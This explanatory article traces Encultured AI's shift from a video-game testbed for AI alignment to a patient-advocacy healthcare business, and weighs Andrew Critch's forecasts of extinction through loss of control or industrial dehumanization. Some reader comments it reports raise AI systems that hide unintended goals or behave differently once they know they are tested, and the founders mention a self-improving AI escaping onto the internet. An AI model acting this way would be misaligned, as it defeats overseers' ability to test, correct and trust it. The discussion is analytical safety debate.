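# Encultured AI's move from video games to healthcare AI, and the reasons given for it

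## What was Encultured AI building before it turned to healthcare?

Encultured AI is a for-profit company from Oakland, California, that Andrew Critch and Nick Hay founded to work on AI safety. In August 2022 the two announced a video game that researchers would also use to test AI systems, by placing them among ordinary players and watching how the systems behaved. By October 2024 the company was working on healthcare instead, and it now does business as HealthcareAgents. Almost all public information about either plan comes from Critch or the company.

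The company was founded in 2021, according to Protocol Labs' jobs board entry *Encultured AI*. Critch is its chief executive. According to his homepage, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch*, he earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked as an algorithmic trader at Jane Street before moving into AI safety research. He worked first at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and from 2017 at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He says in Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch* that since spring 2022 he has run Encultured full time and kept about one day a week for Berkeley. Hay also earned his doctorate at Berkeley, under the AI researcher Stuart Russell, on how an agent can learn to control its own computations. He then worked at Vicarious, a robotics company, according to The Org's *Nick Hay*.

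LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)*, a reference page last updated in December 2024, lists Encultured as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. In 2022, the founders described that purpose as developing technologies that promote the long-term survival and flourishing of humanity and other sentient life.

In practice this meant work on alignment, which is getting an AI system to act in accordance with the values and interests of the people it affects. Researchers need a way to check whether their alignment methods work. A safety benchmark is a standard task or environment for testing AI systems and comparing them on some aspect of safety. Critch and Hay thought safety research had left out much of what makes people hard to help, and they wanted benchmarks that included it.

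### The platform and its benchmarks

Encultured AI set out its plan in three posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The first, *Enabling New Benchmarks* (8 August 2022), described a platform of environments, tasks and tools for building more of both, with consumer products built on top. Researchers inside and outside the company would use the back end to run experiments with the products' users, who would know about this. The founders expected more and more researchers to move into safety work over the following decade, and they wanted to have a testbed ready that could become harder as AI systems improved.

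Some of the benchmarks were for problems that safety researchers already worked on: whether an AI system is truthful, whether it can learn what people want, whether humans can understand what it is doing, and whether it keeps working in unfamiliar situations. The founders argued that these experiments would also improve what the company sold, because the most valuable products are trustworthy and robust. They also wanted to test cooperation between humans and AI systems, ways to prevent harmful collusion among AI systems, and ways for people with conflicting values, such as rival geopolitical factions, to share control of a single system.

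The more distinctive part of the plan concerned what the founders called life-aligned helpers. Theorists often model the person an AI system serves as an abstract agent with preferences but no body. The founders used the term "soft embodiment" for the fact that real people have soft bodies. A benchmark for it would test whether an AI system can assist and care for a creature that it could easily injure. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed, for example, needs information about the patient's body as well as where the patient wants to go. The founders wrote that research on prosthetics, surgery and the remote operation of robots comes closest to the problem, but that people in those fields rarely consider what their work implies for humanity's survival.

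The founders also wanted tests for other awkward properties of living things. Health exists at several scales, from cells and organs to relationships, communities and relations between states, and helping at one scale can do harm at another. Living systems are often badly designed by any simple standard, so a helper cannot assume that they are the best solution to some problem. Living things also maintain boundaries, such as membranes, skin, homes, territories and topics that people will not discuss. Safety researchers had tried to define harmlessness as "minimizing side effects", but Critch and Hay thought that respect for boundaries was often a more exact definition.

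This last idea deserved stronger evidence than the founders gave. They cited the biologist Michael Levin's work on gap junctions, the channels between neighbouring cells. His work shows that opening or closing these channels can make genetically cancerous cells behave normally and healthy cells form tumours. From this and from work on emotions that mammals share, they concluded that the principles of respecting boundaries are simple enough to carry over between species and scales. But a finding about cells does not establish that the same principle holds for households or countries. The founders also mentioned people who have learned to live among lions and bees, but conceded that these cases were illustrations and not strong independent evidence.

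The other neglected subject was culture, from which people acquire much of what they value, especially in childhood. An AI system meant to serve human values therefore has to account for how people learn from one another and how its own presence can change their culture. The founders wanted to test systems in simulations of simplified human-like cultures, whereas most simulations had only autonomous agents. They began with a physics engine, the software that calculates how objects in a virtual world move and collide, so that humans and artificial agents could interact there in rich detail.

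### Choosing a service

The second post, *Providing a Service* (11 August), explained that a platform of this kind needs people in it because testing whether an AI system can align its values with another agent's is much more informative when that agent is human. The founders first thought of paying participants. That led them to consider how to make the work less annoying, partly so that they could pay less, and then to consider offering something people would want for its own sake. They compared six areas on four criteria, looking for a service whose users might not mind a lot of experiments.

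In this comparison, "safe growth" means that the company could follow market incentives as it grew and still end up with something that served its goals. An area is geopolitically stabilizing if one powerful country's progress in it does not frighten the others.

| Area | Useful training data | Safe growth | Tests of physical assistance | Geopolitical stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Yes | Yes | Yes, but simulated | Can be |
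| Healthcare | Hard to get (privacy) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agriculture | Not great | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Therapy | Hard to get (privacy) | Possibly | No | Unclear |
| Social media | Yes | Possibly | No | Not especially |
| Education | Yes | Harder | No | Not especially |

These are the founders' own judgements, each supported by a few sentences of reasoning and no figures. They thought agriculture would not worry rival powers, but a farming tool would not attract many human users. Social media was well suited to experiments with language models, but its interactions did not involve bodies. The founders thought virtual worlds might change this, but they did not want to wait. Therapy did not involve bodies either, and its data was sensitive. They disliked the incentives in education because parents and states pay, while the students are between 5 and 25. They also feared that one state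 might see another's AI tutors as a channel for propaganda.

The founders said healthcare "came close to being our top choice" and was an area they cared deeply about. They had in mind prosthetics and other wearables, which would have involved the company directly with the wellbeing of real bodies, something it wanted benchmarks for. They ruled healthcare out because the bureaucracy around privacy law made it difficult to get data from the industry, although they noted that groups such as OpenMined, which works on ways to study private data without exposing it, were trying to change this.

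Video games scored higher than healthcare only in that column. Healthcare was level or slightly ahead in the other three. Its rating for geopolitics was a plain "yes" where games got "can be", and its physical assistance would have been real rather than simulated. The founders accepted simulated bodies in exchange for a large supply of willing people. Their objection to healthcare was also specific to that time, since they blamed "today's data privacy climate" in the note under their table. The objection did not imply that healthcare was a poor place to do alignment research.

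The case for games relied heavily on the claim that a game company's interests match its players', because players pay only for what they find fun. A reader objected in a comment on the post that game companies have every incentive to make their games as addictive as they can without driving people away. The objection is a good one because people also pay for things they later regret, even though the person who pays for a game is usually the person who plays it, which avoids the problem the founders saw in education.

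### The game

On 18 August, in *Building a Video Game*, Encultured AI announced its choice to build a video game and gave the clearest example of how the game could test an AI. Suppose a new experimental AI enters a game that many people are enjoying in many different ways. It might wreck what the players have built, or more subtly shift the game's culture in a direction they dislike. If it ruins the fun for everyone in either way, the founders argued, it probably should not act on its own in the real world. With enough success as a game company, they also hoped to challenge the leading AI laboratories to have their systems play the game in a way that humans end up endorsing.

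The two versions of the test require different amounts of trust. If a system spoils a game, the developer has found a fault with little at stake. If it behaves well, the result is informative only to the extent that the game resembles the outside world. The founders drew a firm conclusion only from failure, but challenging laboratories to pass the test would be of little use unless passing also meant something.

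They wrote that Encultured would not save the world by itself, and that they did not want the amount of control over the world that doing so would take. They wanted the game to reward cooperation over conflict, contain no entities capable of conscious suffering, and never let a self-improving AI form inside it and escape onto the internet. They also promised to keep the product useful for experiments however it developed, a promise that the later move to healthcare would make harder to keep. They explained why the game should be fun but did not describe what a player would do in it.

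### What readers doubted

Several readers questioned how much it would mean for an AI to pass a test in the game. One argued that once an AI knows it is being tested in a game, there is basically no reason to expect it to behave the same way elsewhere, and that among thousands of public players, somebody will surely give the secret away. A few experts under tight control could keep the secret better, the reader added, but would produce too little data. This is a serious objection, because the project chose a game in order to have a crowd of ordinary players. Another reader agreed about the danger and thought the project worthwhile only if the public game used well-vetted models under close watch, with separate high-security settings for new ones.

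A reader of the first post had already put the chance of failure at 90%, while allowing that the failure might be useful. The reader's reasons were that a system may acquire unintended goals in training and hide them, and that an AI far more capable than humans would have little reason to care about human culture, much as humans care little for weaker animals. Critch addressed neither point in his reply. The reader had also congratulated him on founding an organization on his own, and Critch answered that he had founded it with Hay.

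Other doubts were about whether the company could make a game at all. One reader, who had abandoned several game projects, saw a lot about AI on the company's website but no vacancy for a game designer. This reader put the chance that the founders would find the work shockingly hard and give up within a year at about 80%. Other readers pointed out that the team included Brandon Reinhart, a professional developer since 1998 who had worked on *Unreal Tournament* at Epic Games and spent 12 years at Valve, where his projects included *Team Fortress 2* and *Dota 2*. The forecaster admitted missing this but still wanted to know what the game was about.

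Reinhart's record addressed the charge of inexperience, but commenters on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good where Encultured AI also posted its announcement, had a more practical suggestion. They proposed working with existing games instead of building a new one, which could fail simply because too few people liked it. The company could put its AI into *Minecraft* or *Terraria*, which already had players and were easy to modify, or it could build AI for existing studios in return for permission to run experiments. Either option would have supplied human users sooner, but the founders would have given up the control over physics and rules that they needed for soft bodies, among other things.

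Another reader on the same forum asked about the board, the investors, and any mechanism that would hold the company to its mission when its financial goals conflicted with that mission, but nobody in the thread answered.

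## When did the company change course, and what healthcare work did it do?

Encultured AI had publicly turned to healthcare by about July 2024, less than two years after it announced the video game. The earliest sign is a thread on the discussion forum awful.systems, where a user called Sailor Sega Saturn quoted the company's blog and mocked the company as an alignment and gaming start-up "pivoting to healthcare". The date is estimated from the age of the comments in an archived copy, and the blog post may be older. The quotations are second-hand, from people who disliked the company.

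It is harder to say when work on the game stopped. The change could have come at any point between the August 2022 announcement and the summer of 2024. A Singapore Conference on AI biography dated 4 December 2023 introduces Critch as Encultured's chief executive but mentions neither games nor healthcare, so it fits both businesses. Other people's descriptions of the company went out of date and nobody corrected them. An undated author page at Tech Policy Press calls Encultured "a small AI-focussed video game company", and LessWrong's reference page still gave the testing platform as the main strategy in December 2024, two months after Critch had published an essay on why he was working in healthcare.

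In a post that Sailor Sega Saturn quoted, Encultured said it had started in gaming to make progress on how humans and AI systems interact, and that it hoped the results would be useful well beyond entertainment. Since then, the company wrote, "we've considered healthcare as a likely next step for us after gaming". Its distant goal was "artificial general healthcare", meaning technology that could repair damage in anything from cells to groups of people.

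This explanation is believable, since healthcare had been a close runner-up in 2022, but it is incomplete. The founders had ruled healthcare out because of access to patient data, and in the quoted passages they did not say what had changed about that access or why they were leaving games at that point. In another passage in the thread, which described its gaming plan, the company promised "a singular focus on video game development" because games would give the best feedback for testing new AI models.

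### What became of the game

No game, testing platform or report on the gaming work appears to be public. Another user in the awful.systems thread asked what the company had worked on during its gaming years, and Sailor Sega Saturn could find no details beyond the blog's brief explanation. LessWrong's page about the company lists only the three announcements from August 2022 and an appendix of research examples, all written before there could have been any results. A reader of the game announcement pointed out two years later that the company had moved to healthcare, which the reader thought might be unrelated, and wanted to read more.

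In his October 2024 essay, Critch wrote that he had worked "within video game environments tailored to include caretaking relationships" before moving to healthcare in the real economy. This matches the 2022 idea of testing whether an AI can look after a vulnerable creature, and it suggests that the company did some work on such environments. He did not say whether anyone outside the company had played in them, whether researchers had run experiments there, or what the team had learned.

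The game may have proved too difficult or too expensive, or the founders may have had a working prototype and come to prefer healthcare. Without knowing when or why the company changed course, nobody can tell whether the reader who expected them to give up within a year was right.

### The service for patients

A reader of Critch's essay found the description on the HealthcareAgents website vague and asked him to walk through an example. Critch replied with an outline of the work, though not with a real case:

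1. A patient hires the company to collect their medical records into one place.
2. The company researches a health question for the patient.
3. It helps the patient prepare for a doctor's appointment, with good questions drawn from the research.
4. Afterwards the patient can have their data deleted, or hire the company again for more research or other help.

The company's service is a form of patient advocacy, which means helping patients deal with medical care. The company builds and uses its AI tools while doing this work, and Critch said it does not train AI on sensitive patient data.

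Suppose a patient has seen three specialists about recurring headaches, and each holds separate records. HealthcareAgents could gather the records, look into whether two of the prescribed drugs might be interacting, and give the patient a few questions for the next appointment. The doctor would still decide on the diagnosis and treatment, so they can catch a mistake in the research before it does harm. A mistake could still waste a short appointment or worry the patient needlessly. Critch did not say how the company divides the work between people and AI, or who checks the research before a patient sees it.

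This arrangement also avoids much of the founders' earlier difficulty with data, because the patient asks for the records to be collected and the company needs only that patient's records.

Critch compared the business to PicnicHealth, which also brings a patient's records together. He said PicnicHealth specifically matches patients with clinical trials, while his company does more general research and advocacy. General research could help more people, since most patients with a question for their doctor are not looking for a trial. But it is harder to judge whether someone asked their doctor better questions than whether they qualify for a trial.

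### Brand names and a second service

Encultured AI's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare*, which was online in March 2026, listed two services, patient advocacy and clinician support. The second would make doctors and other health workers clients too, but the form did not describe what they would get. The company wrote that it was serving mostly clients in the United States and might expand elsewhere. Applicants also listed every US state where they spent at least a month a year. The company gave no reason for this, but rules on medical services and health data differ between states.

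According to the form, people could arrive from advertisements for HealthcareAgents, BayesMed or Encultured itself, or less commonly for CureWith, HealthyWith, HealWith or MedThrough. Encultured AI said it was "experimenting with" these names, so they should not be counted as seven separate businesses. BayesMed, one of the earlier names, is described in the awful.systems thread as a business of Encultured AI, which by then called itself a research and development company focused on human–AI interaction and healthcare applications of AI.

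By 2026 a small company offering this kind of help had much larger competitors. Best Practice AI's *AI Daily Brief* includes the opening of an *MIT Technology Review* newsletter on the growing number of AI health tools. Microsoft is the first company named, and the newsletter's writers asked how well these tools work. HealthcareAgents must answer the same question and persuade patients to hire a little-known company when a familiar one may offer something similar. Its best argument is probably that it tracks down records and prepares for a particular appointment, if it does this more thoroughly than a general tool would.

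### theMultiplicity.ai

Critch now lists theMultiplicity.ai, alongside Encultured AI and HealthcareAgents, as part of his full-time job. The service sends one question to several AI models and brings their answers together in a single chat. According to its listing on G2, a software marketplace, it uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, summarizes where they agree, and analyzes where they disagree. Users can also have the models rank options or estimate a quantity, and teams can work on the answers together. There is a free trial, and the starter plan costs $5 a month.

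Comparing models in this way can show a user that an answer is less certain than it seemed from any one model's response. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

Such a tool could be useful for researching a patient's question, but neither G2 nor *theMultiplicity.ai*, its entry in Indexator.ai's directory of AI companies, connects it with healthcare. Critch's list does not show whether HealthcareAgents uses the tool or whether it is a separate line of business. The tool seems to be small, since Indexator.ai lists about 3,000 visits a month and two user reviews.

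### Clients, money and results

Encultured has not disclosed how many patients or clinicians it has served, what it charges, its revenue or how many people it employs. Critch has written of his "team" and "colleagues" in healthcare without giving a number. The waitlist shows that the company was looking for clients, but not how many it had, since a company may keep a waitlist because it has more clients than it can handle or because it has barely opened.

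VCBacked, a third-party database of start-up funding, reports that Encultured has raised $4.1 million in total, most recently in a round announced in March 2023. If that date is right, the round came more than a year before the first known public sign of the healthcare business. VCBacked still describes Encultured as a video game company. It is not publicly known whether investors have since put in money specifically for healthcare.

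No clinical results are public either. Even without a large medical trial, the company could report how often doctors judged its research accurate, how often it found an error or a gap in a patient's records, or whether a question it suggested changed a decision at an appointment. Without such data, Critch's outline shows what HealthcareAgents offers to do, but not how well it does it.

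## What reasons did Andrew Critch give, and do they hold up?

Critch explained his work in healthcare in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, which he posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2024. He expects AI to cause human extinction by one of two routes, thinks people neglect the slower one, and hopes that businesses that serve humans can help block it. He wrote mostly for effective altruists and wanted more of them to start companies. His cofounder Hay did not sign the essay, so the reasons in it are Critch's own.

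### The forecasts

By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, Critch means AI that can perform all aspects of human labour. He gave it a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving before the end of 2029. It did not arrive in 2025, which is only weak evidence against a forecast of one in five. He put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%, and divided the remaining 85% between two routes:

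| | Loss of control | Industrial dehumanization |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Humans lose control of one of the first AGI systems | Automated industries gradually form an economy without humans |
| Chance of extinction this way | 35% | A further 50% |
| Largest part of that chance | 28%, before 2030 | 40%, between 2030 and 2040 |
| When the last humans die in that case | Before 2040 | Between 2040 and 2050 |

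Critch's "further 50%" for the second route is a share of all possible futures, including the 35% in which loss of control has already doomed everyone. In the remaining 65%, the chance that humanity dies out by the second route is 50 in 65, or about 77%, so this route is more dangerous than the 50% may suggest. When a reader in the LessWrong discussion asked whether the two routes overlapped, Critch said they did not. If humans lose control of an AI and it then builds an economy without them, he counts this in the 35%.

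He did not derive these numbers. He based his date for AGI on years of study and more than a decade of private forecasting practice, and he did not expect debate to change his mind. Nobody else can check a private record, so the forecasts mainly show how strongly he holds his view. The total risk depends heavily on the 77%. If that figure were 10%, the total would fall from 85% to about 42%, and most of the remainder would come from loss of control, the problem that Critch considers less neglected.

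### Industrial dehumanization and successionism

Critch divides industries into two groups. The machine economy contains those needed to create and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight. The human economy contains those that serve humans but not machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. He fears that companies will automate the machine economy until its industries can supply one another with everything they need, without human workers or customers. The human economy would shrink, and people would eventually die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three, even if no single AI system seized power.

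Critch is glad that researchers are working on making AI obedient, because this helps prevent loss of control. But an obedient AI can serve an owner who does not care whether humanity survives. For example, if the owner of a mining company tells an obedient AI to extract as much metal as possible for robot factories, even if this poisons a region's water, making the AI more obedient would not protect the people who drink that water.

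Critch thinks such owners will exist because of what he calls successionism. A successionist expects machines to replace humanity and humans to die out within our lifetimes, and accepts this. He said people can come to accept it through selfishness or loyalty to a tribe, shortsightedness, hatred of humanity, willingness to sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, romantic love for an AI, or the belief that AI systems are humanity's children. He expects 1–10% of humans to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they die too.

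From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction in the service of other goals. These conversations were not a survey, and someone who says humanity deserves to be replaced may do nothing about it. Some of his examples also fit his definition badly. He compares shortsighted people to oil executives who ignore global warming, but such people may not foresee extinction, let alone accept it, and a convincing warning might change their minds.

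One reader made a similar point about people in general, arguing that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The reader thought it should therefore be easier to find support for preventing extinction than to get people to agree that it is coming and on which policies would stop it. The reader suggested using AI to help people reach that agreement, and noted that a slow extinction would leave years to do so. Critch did not answer. The point weakens successionism as an explanation, because a minority of 1–10% can get its way only if everyone else fails to notice or to act together.

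Three months after Critch's essay, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gave a reason to think that everyone else might fail. It argued that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on them. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to replace people even when nobody wishes humanity harm. People may object, but the companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, through which people would resist.

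This supports Critch's worry better than successionism does, because it requires only ordinary competition. The support is not entirely independent, since Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier work by Critch and Stuart Russell. They also claim less than Critch does. They give no probability, and they argue mainly that humans would lose their influence, which could then plausibly lead to extinction.

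*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from dying out, and points out that humans might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any real say in where civilization goes. Critch's 50% is for extinction alone, so he also needs to show that an economy with no use for humans would kill them. He named possible causes of death but did not explain why they would leave no survivors. Kulveit and colleagues went a little further, arguing that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities.

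The reader who asked whether the two routes overlapped also doubted that the slower route would have time to finish. The reader argued that technology able to replace the whole economy could probably also kill everyone quickly, by design or by accident, even if humans had solved the control problem. Critch agreed that any extinction completed within a decade would most likely come from loss of control, and replied that his slower route runs until 2050. His forecast therefore has no obvious place for people using obedient AI to kill everyone within a few months.

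The opposite criticism is that humans would resist more. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the opposition that such changes would provoke. People organize against new technologies, and societies sometimes reverse course. Jedlička was not writing about Critch, but a 77% chance of extinction after AGI would require nearly all such resistance to fail. The criticism is a reason to distrust so high a number, though not to be complacent, because Jedlička also expects that conflict over AI could itself be severely disruptive.

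### Industries that need living customers

Critch listed three ways to oppose successionism: social movements that celebrate humanity, laws that require human involvement in industry, and businesses that strengthen the human economy. He thinks all three help, and he chose business because he considers it more neglected and possibly more powerful.

Critch argues that a hospital or a drug company earns money only while there are patients, so it has a commercial interest in policies that keep people alive and well. Regulatory capture normally means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Critch wants humanity to do something similar, as a special interest group competing with machines. For this to work, the world would have to agree to protect human industries permanently, and those industries would have to gain enough from AI over roughly five years for humans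 to keep pace with machines.

Critch cited ChatGPT as evidence for putting business ahead of policy. He thought that releasing GPT-4 as a product anyone could try did far more to make people take AGI seriously than all the earlier reports and arguments. He also argued that successful companies can fund themselves and lobby for good laws, and that the more good people do with existing AI, the less tempted they will be to take risks with superintelligence in the hope that it will solve every problem.

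The ChatGPT example shows that a product can change opinions about the thing it demonstrates. A patient who gets help with medical records sees that AI can be useful in healthcare, but learns nothing about industrial dehumanization. A reader also questioned whether business was neglected, given how many people already work in these industries. Critch's complaint was about effective altruists, and he may be right about them. But healthcare is already an enormous industry with plenty of lobbyists, and one small company adds very little to its political influence.

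The reader who had asked about overlapping forecasts also made the most direct challenge, asking how humans could keep their hold over regulation if they had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that he had no model for that situation, because humans must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He wants to preserve the power humans still have in healthcare as its final consumers.

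That answer is coherent, but it doesn't explain how consumers would keep their power. Someone who loses a job to AI has less to spend on healthcare. Kulveit and colleagues warned that as people's share of spending falls, markets may stop making goods for humans and turn to more profitable work for AI. A healthcare company has a commercial interest in patients who can pay, or whose governments will pay for them, but it cannot supply the wages or taxes that fund those payments.

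Its interest in patients is also narrower than Critch's argument requires, because a company can profit from treating people who have no influence, as long as somebody pays. The reader who asked about enforcement suspected that even success would give humans little more than "the Earth as a retirement home". Another reader asked Critch to describe the 15% of futures in which humanity survives, and got no answer.

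Other readers thought machine industries would outgrow human ones. One expected industries run by AI to take all the resources, leaving healthcare with none even if nobody automated it. Someone else explained that Critch divides industries by whom they serve, not by who runs them, so AI could run human healthcare. This clears up a misunderstanding but does not solve the problem of resources. Another reader argued more generally that machines can scale up much faster than anything specific to humans, which will soon be tiny and easy to ignore by comparison.

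Some invented numbers illustrate how fast this could happen. If a machine economy and a human economy started at equal size, and the machine economy doubled every year while the human economy grew by 10% a year, then after ten years the human economy would be more than two and a half times its original size but only about a quarter of one percent of the total. Its lobbyists would face opponents roughly 400 times as rich. Critch's remedy therefore works only if humans use their political power early, while they still have most of it, or if the machine economy grows much more slowly than he fears.

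*Gradual Disempowerment* supports Critch's diagnosis much more than his remedy. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They proposed tracking how wealth is divided between AI-heavy and human-centred industries, a distinction close to Critch's own. But they also pointed out that lobbying can harm the public as easily as help it, as when tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and culture. Healthcare companies would lobby for their own profits, which will not always match their patients' interests.

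*Position* (2026), which builds on that diagnosis, recommends taxing the use of AI and passing the tax law before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. Such a tax could fill one of the gaps in Critch's plan by paying for services that people can no longer afford. It could also make the other problem worse, because a government that relies on AI taxes depends less on its people. Kulveit and colleagues gave a similar warning about redistribution by the state.

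One reader who later returned to Critch's essay still did not believe its theory of change. They thought the essay never really made the full case and doubted that it had persuaded anyone to do this work for the right reasons. This seems fair as a judgement of the remedy, because Critch explained why a healthcare industry would want humans to survive, but not how it would prevail against much richer industries or how much his own company could contribute.

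### Why healthcare in particular

Critch encouraged people to start businesses anywhere in the human economy but gave five reasons for preferring healthcare himself. He saw healthcare as a valuable setting for alignment work and health as a technically interesting concept, and both of these reasons relate to the company's original purpose. The other three are about health, geopolitics and the company.

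His first reason was that good healthcare adds quality-adjusted life years, which measure both how long and how well people live. One year in full health counts the same as two years at half of full health. This reason does not depend on his forecasts, because a patient who gets a correct diagnosis sooner is better off whether or not AGI arrives. It justifies working in healthcare in general, but the company has not published the results needed to judge whether it justifies this company's work.

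Critch also thinks healthcare is relatively unlikely to alarm rival powers. If the United States or China developed much better healthcare, he would not expect the other to be very frightened, but a lead in education or entertainment could look like a lead in propaganda. He considers agriculture fairly safe in this respect too.

In the 2022 comparison, the founders said that games "can be" geopolitically stabilizing. That is compatible with Critch's later warning about entertainment, because a game can bring players from rival countries together or spread one government's message. But Critch did not connect the warning with the company's earlier choice of entertainment. Healthcare already had the better rating in 2022, so geopolitics cannot explain the timing of the move.

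Critch's last reason was that he thought the company itself, HealthcareAgents, could contribute to patient advocacy and diagnosis on a large scale. He also hoped to make progress on life extension research, starting between 2027 and 2030. He named Hay and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, as his co-founders, and said both had thought about AI's effects on humanity for well over a decade. That is some evidence that they are committed to the mission, but it doesn't show that they have any skill in medicine. Critch wrote that he would be content if only some of these bets succeeded, as long as the company made a real contribution to healthcare and helped to counter successionism.

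### Why not work for an AI lab or a government?

Critch thinks loss of control of AI has a 35% chance of killing everyone, and would do so sooner than industrial dehumanization, so he expected readers to ask why he was not working on it full time. He replied that the question leaves out most of the economy, and that he still spent 1 to 1.5 days a week on the control problem, through Berkeley and as a volunteer for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker. He also believes he is good at seeing problems five or more years ahead. He began working on AI control in 2012, when few others did, and many more people were working on it by 2024. He thought the possible disappearance of the healthcare industry in the 2030s was the next such problem. He also said he would find it rewarding to help people with their health even if humanity did not survive, and that he wanted to encourage other morally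 driven people to go into business.

A reader with lower estimates of both risks agreed that the slower one might be just as large, partly because frightened people would probably prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Another reader replied that the leaders of the major AI companies were eager for such an explosion.

Critch's own numbers support his choice more strongly than he pointed out. Eliminating loss of control would raise humanity's chance of survival only from 15% to about 23%, because industrial dehumanization would still end 77% of the rescued futures. Eliminating industrial dehumanization would raise it to 65%. But this comparison leaves out how hard each risk is to reduce. Critch could name a fairly definite measure against loss of control, namely regulation that allows many uses of AI but strictly forbids fully automated AI research. To prevent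 industrial dehumanization, he needs the whole world to favour human industries permanently, and a healthcare start-up is a very small step towards that.

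## How much of the original alignment plan survived the change?

Critch presents healthcare as the latest stage of his research on risks from many interacting AI systems. He wrote in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that he became interested in these risks around 2015 and 2016. He expected researchers to neglect them even more than the risk from a single dominant system, because they are harder to turn into concrete problems. He worked on them first through open-source game theory, then through video games that involved caretaking, and then through healthcare.

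Open-source game theory studies programs that can read each other's code before they act, so a program can check whether another will cooperate and cooperate only if it will. In caretaking, the creature receiving care cannot read the helper's code and may be easy to hurt. Most patients are in that position, so caretaking games lead naturally to healthcare, but it is harder to see how game theory leads to caretaking. A company that helps one patient at a time is also not studying interactions among many AI systems. Healthcare now connects with the risks from those interactions mainly through Critch's economic argument that industries that serve humans help them keep their power.

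Critch added that it "sadly" took him most of the years from 2012 to 2021 to see that he should be working on for-profit feedback loops. He meant building a business whose products help people, so that the business does more good as it grows. This explains why he founded a company in 2021, but not why he moved from games to healthcare, since it applies equally to both.

He gave this account after the change, when it is easy to find a pattern in one's own career, but some of the pattern is older. In its first post of 2022, Encultured AI already wanted to test whether AI could look after living creatures. It also cited *Mammalian Value Systems*, a 2016 paper in which Hay and Gopal Sarma argued that research on the emotions mammals share should inform alignment. The founders counted nurturance among the emotions that help animals manage the boundaries between them. An interest in care therefore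 predates both the healthcare business and the company.

### Caring for someone who can refuse

Two of Critch's reasons for choosing healthcare concern alignment directly. One is that a healthcare AI has to help take care of people while "respecting our autonomy and informed consent". Informed consent means that a patient agrees to or refuses a treatment after understanding what it involves. Critch thinks a developer has to solve such problems even to decide what it means for an AI to be aligned with humanity.

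Suppose a doctor recommends a blood thinner to a woman with an irregular heartbeat to lower her risk of stroke. Her father once bled badly while taking such a drug, and she wants to decline. She asks an AI to help her prepare for the appointment. If its developer took alignment to mean obedience, the AI would help her word the refusal, even if she had misunderstood what the drug does. If the developer took it to mean protecting her health, the AI might emphasize the risk of stroke and play down the risk of bleeding until she agreed to take the drug.

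An AI that respected informed consent would instead ask what worries her, explain both risks, and suggest that she ask whether her father's drug is the one on offer and whether there are alternatives. Then it would help her tell the doctor whatever she decided.

Even then, the developer still has to decide how the AI should describe a risk and whether it should raise it again. "Three in a hundred" sounds more alarming than "97 in a hundred will be fine", although both can describe the same risk. If the patient says she has heard enough about strokes, the AI could drop the subject or mention them once more. These problems hardly arise in a theory that models a person as an agent with fixed preferences, because such an agent already knows what it wants. Critch is right that real patients force a developer to be more exact.

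Two of Critch's reasons for choosing healthcare also conflict in this example. He values healthcare because it adds quality-adjusted life years, and an AI that maximized those years would press the patient to take the drug if it would give patients like her more healthy years on average. Critch did not say which reason comes first, but his emphasis on autonomy suggests that the patient's decision should take priority.

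On its waitlist form, Encultured AI offers services to clinicians as well as patients, so the doctor could be a client too. The doctor might want help persuading the woman to accept the drug while she wants help refusing it. In 2022 the founders hoped to study how people with conflicting values could share control of one AI system, and this would be a small, everyday case of that problem. The company has not explained publicly how it would handle such a conflict.

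Healthcare of this kind tests only part of alignment, however. A patient can ignore the AI, and her doctor can correct it. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave if it could manipulate her without anyone noticing. Medicine also has long-established consent rules, which give a developer a standard for judging an AI but leave less to discover.

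### Health from cells to societies

Critch's other reason related to alignment is that health may mean much the same at every scale. He wrote that healthy cells, organs, people, families, businesses and countries share "self-sustenance, harmony with others, and flexible but functional boundaries". He hoped that neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning, would help researchers define these ideas in precise technical terms within a few years. They could then use the results to help humanity flourish at many scales at once.

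The idea of boundaries comes from the company's first plan. Critch and Hay wrote in 2022 that boundaries are more specific than ordinary constraints because they mark out the regions in which a living system functions. Medicine shows why this could be useful. Major surgery has enormous effects on a patient's body but respects the patient's boundaries if the patient has agreed to it, whereas a harmless injection given in secret violates them despite having almost no effect. An AI that only tried to minimize its side effects would wrongly avoid the surgery and allow the injection.

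Critch's favourite model for the larger scales is immunology. Immune cells detect and attack threats locally, without central control, and they have to leave the body's own tissue alone. If they do too little, infections spread, and if they do too much, they cause autoimmune disease. Critch thinks humanity could learn from this how to stay secure while keeping power distributed, and he noted that Barack Obama made a similar comparison in a 2016 interview with *Wired*.

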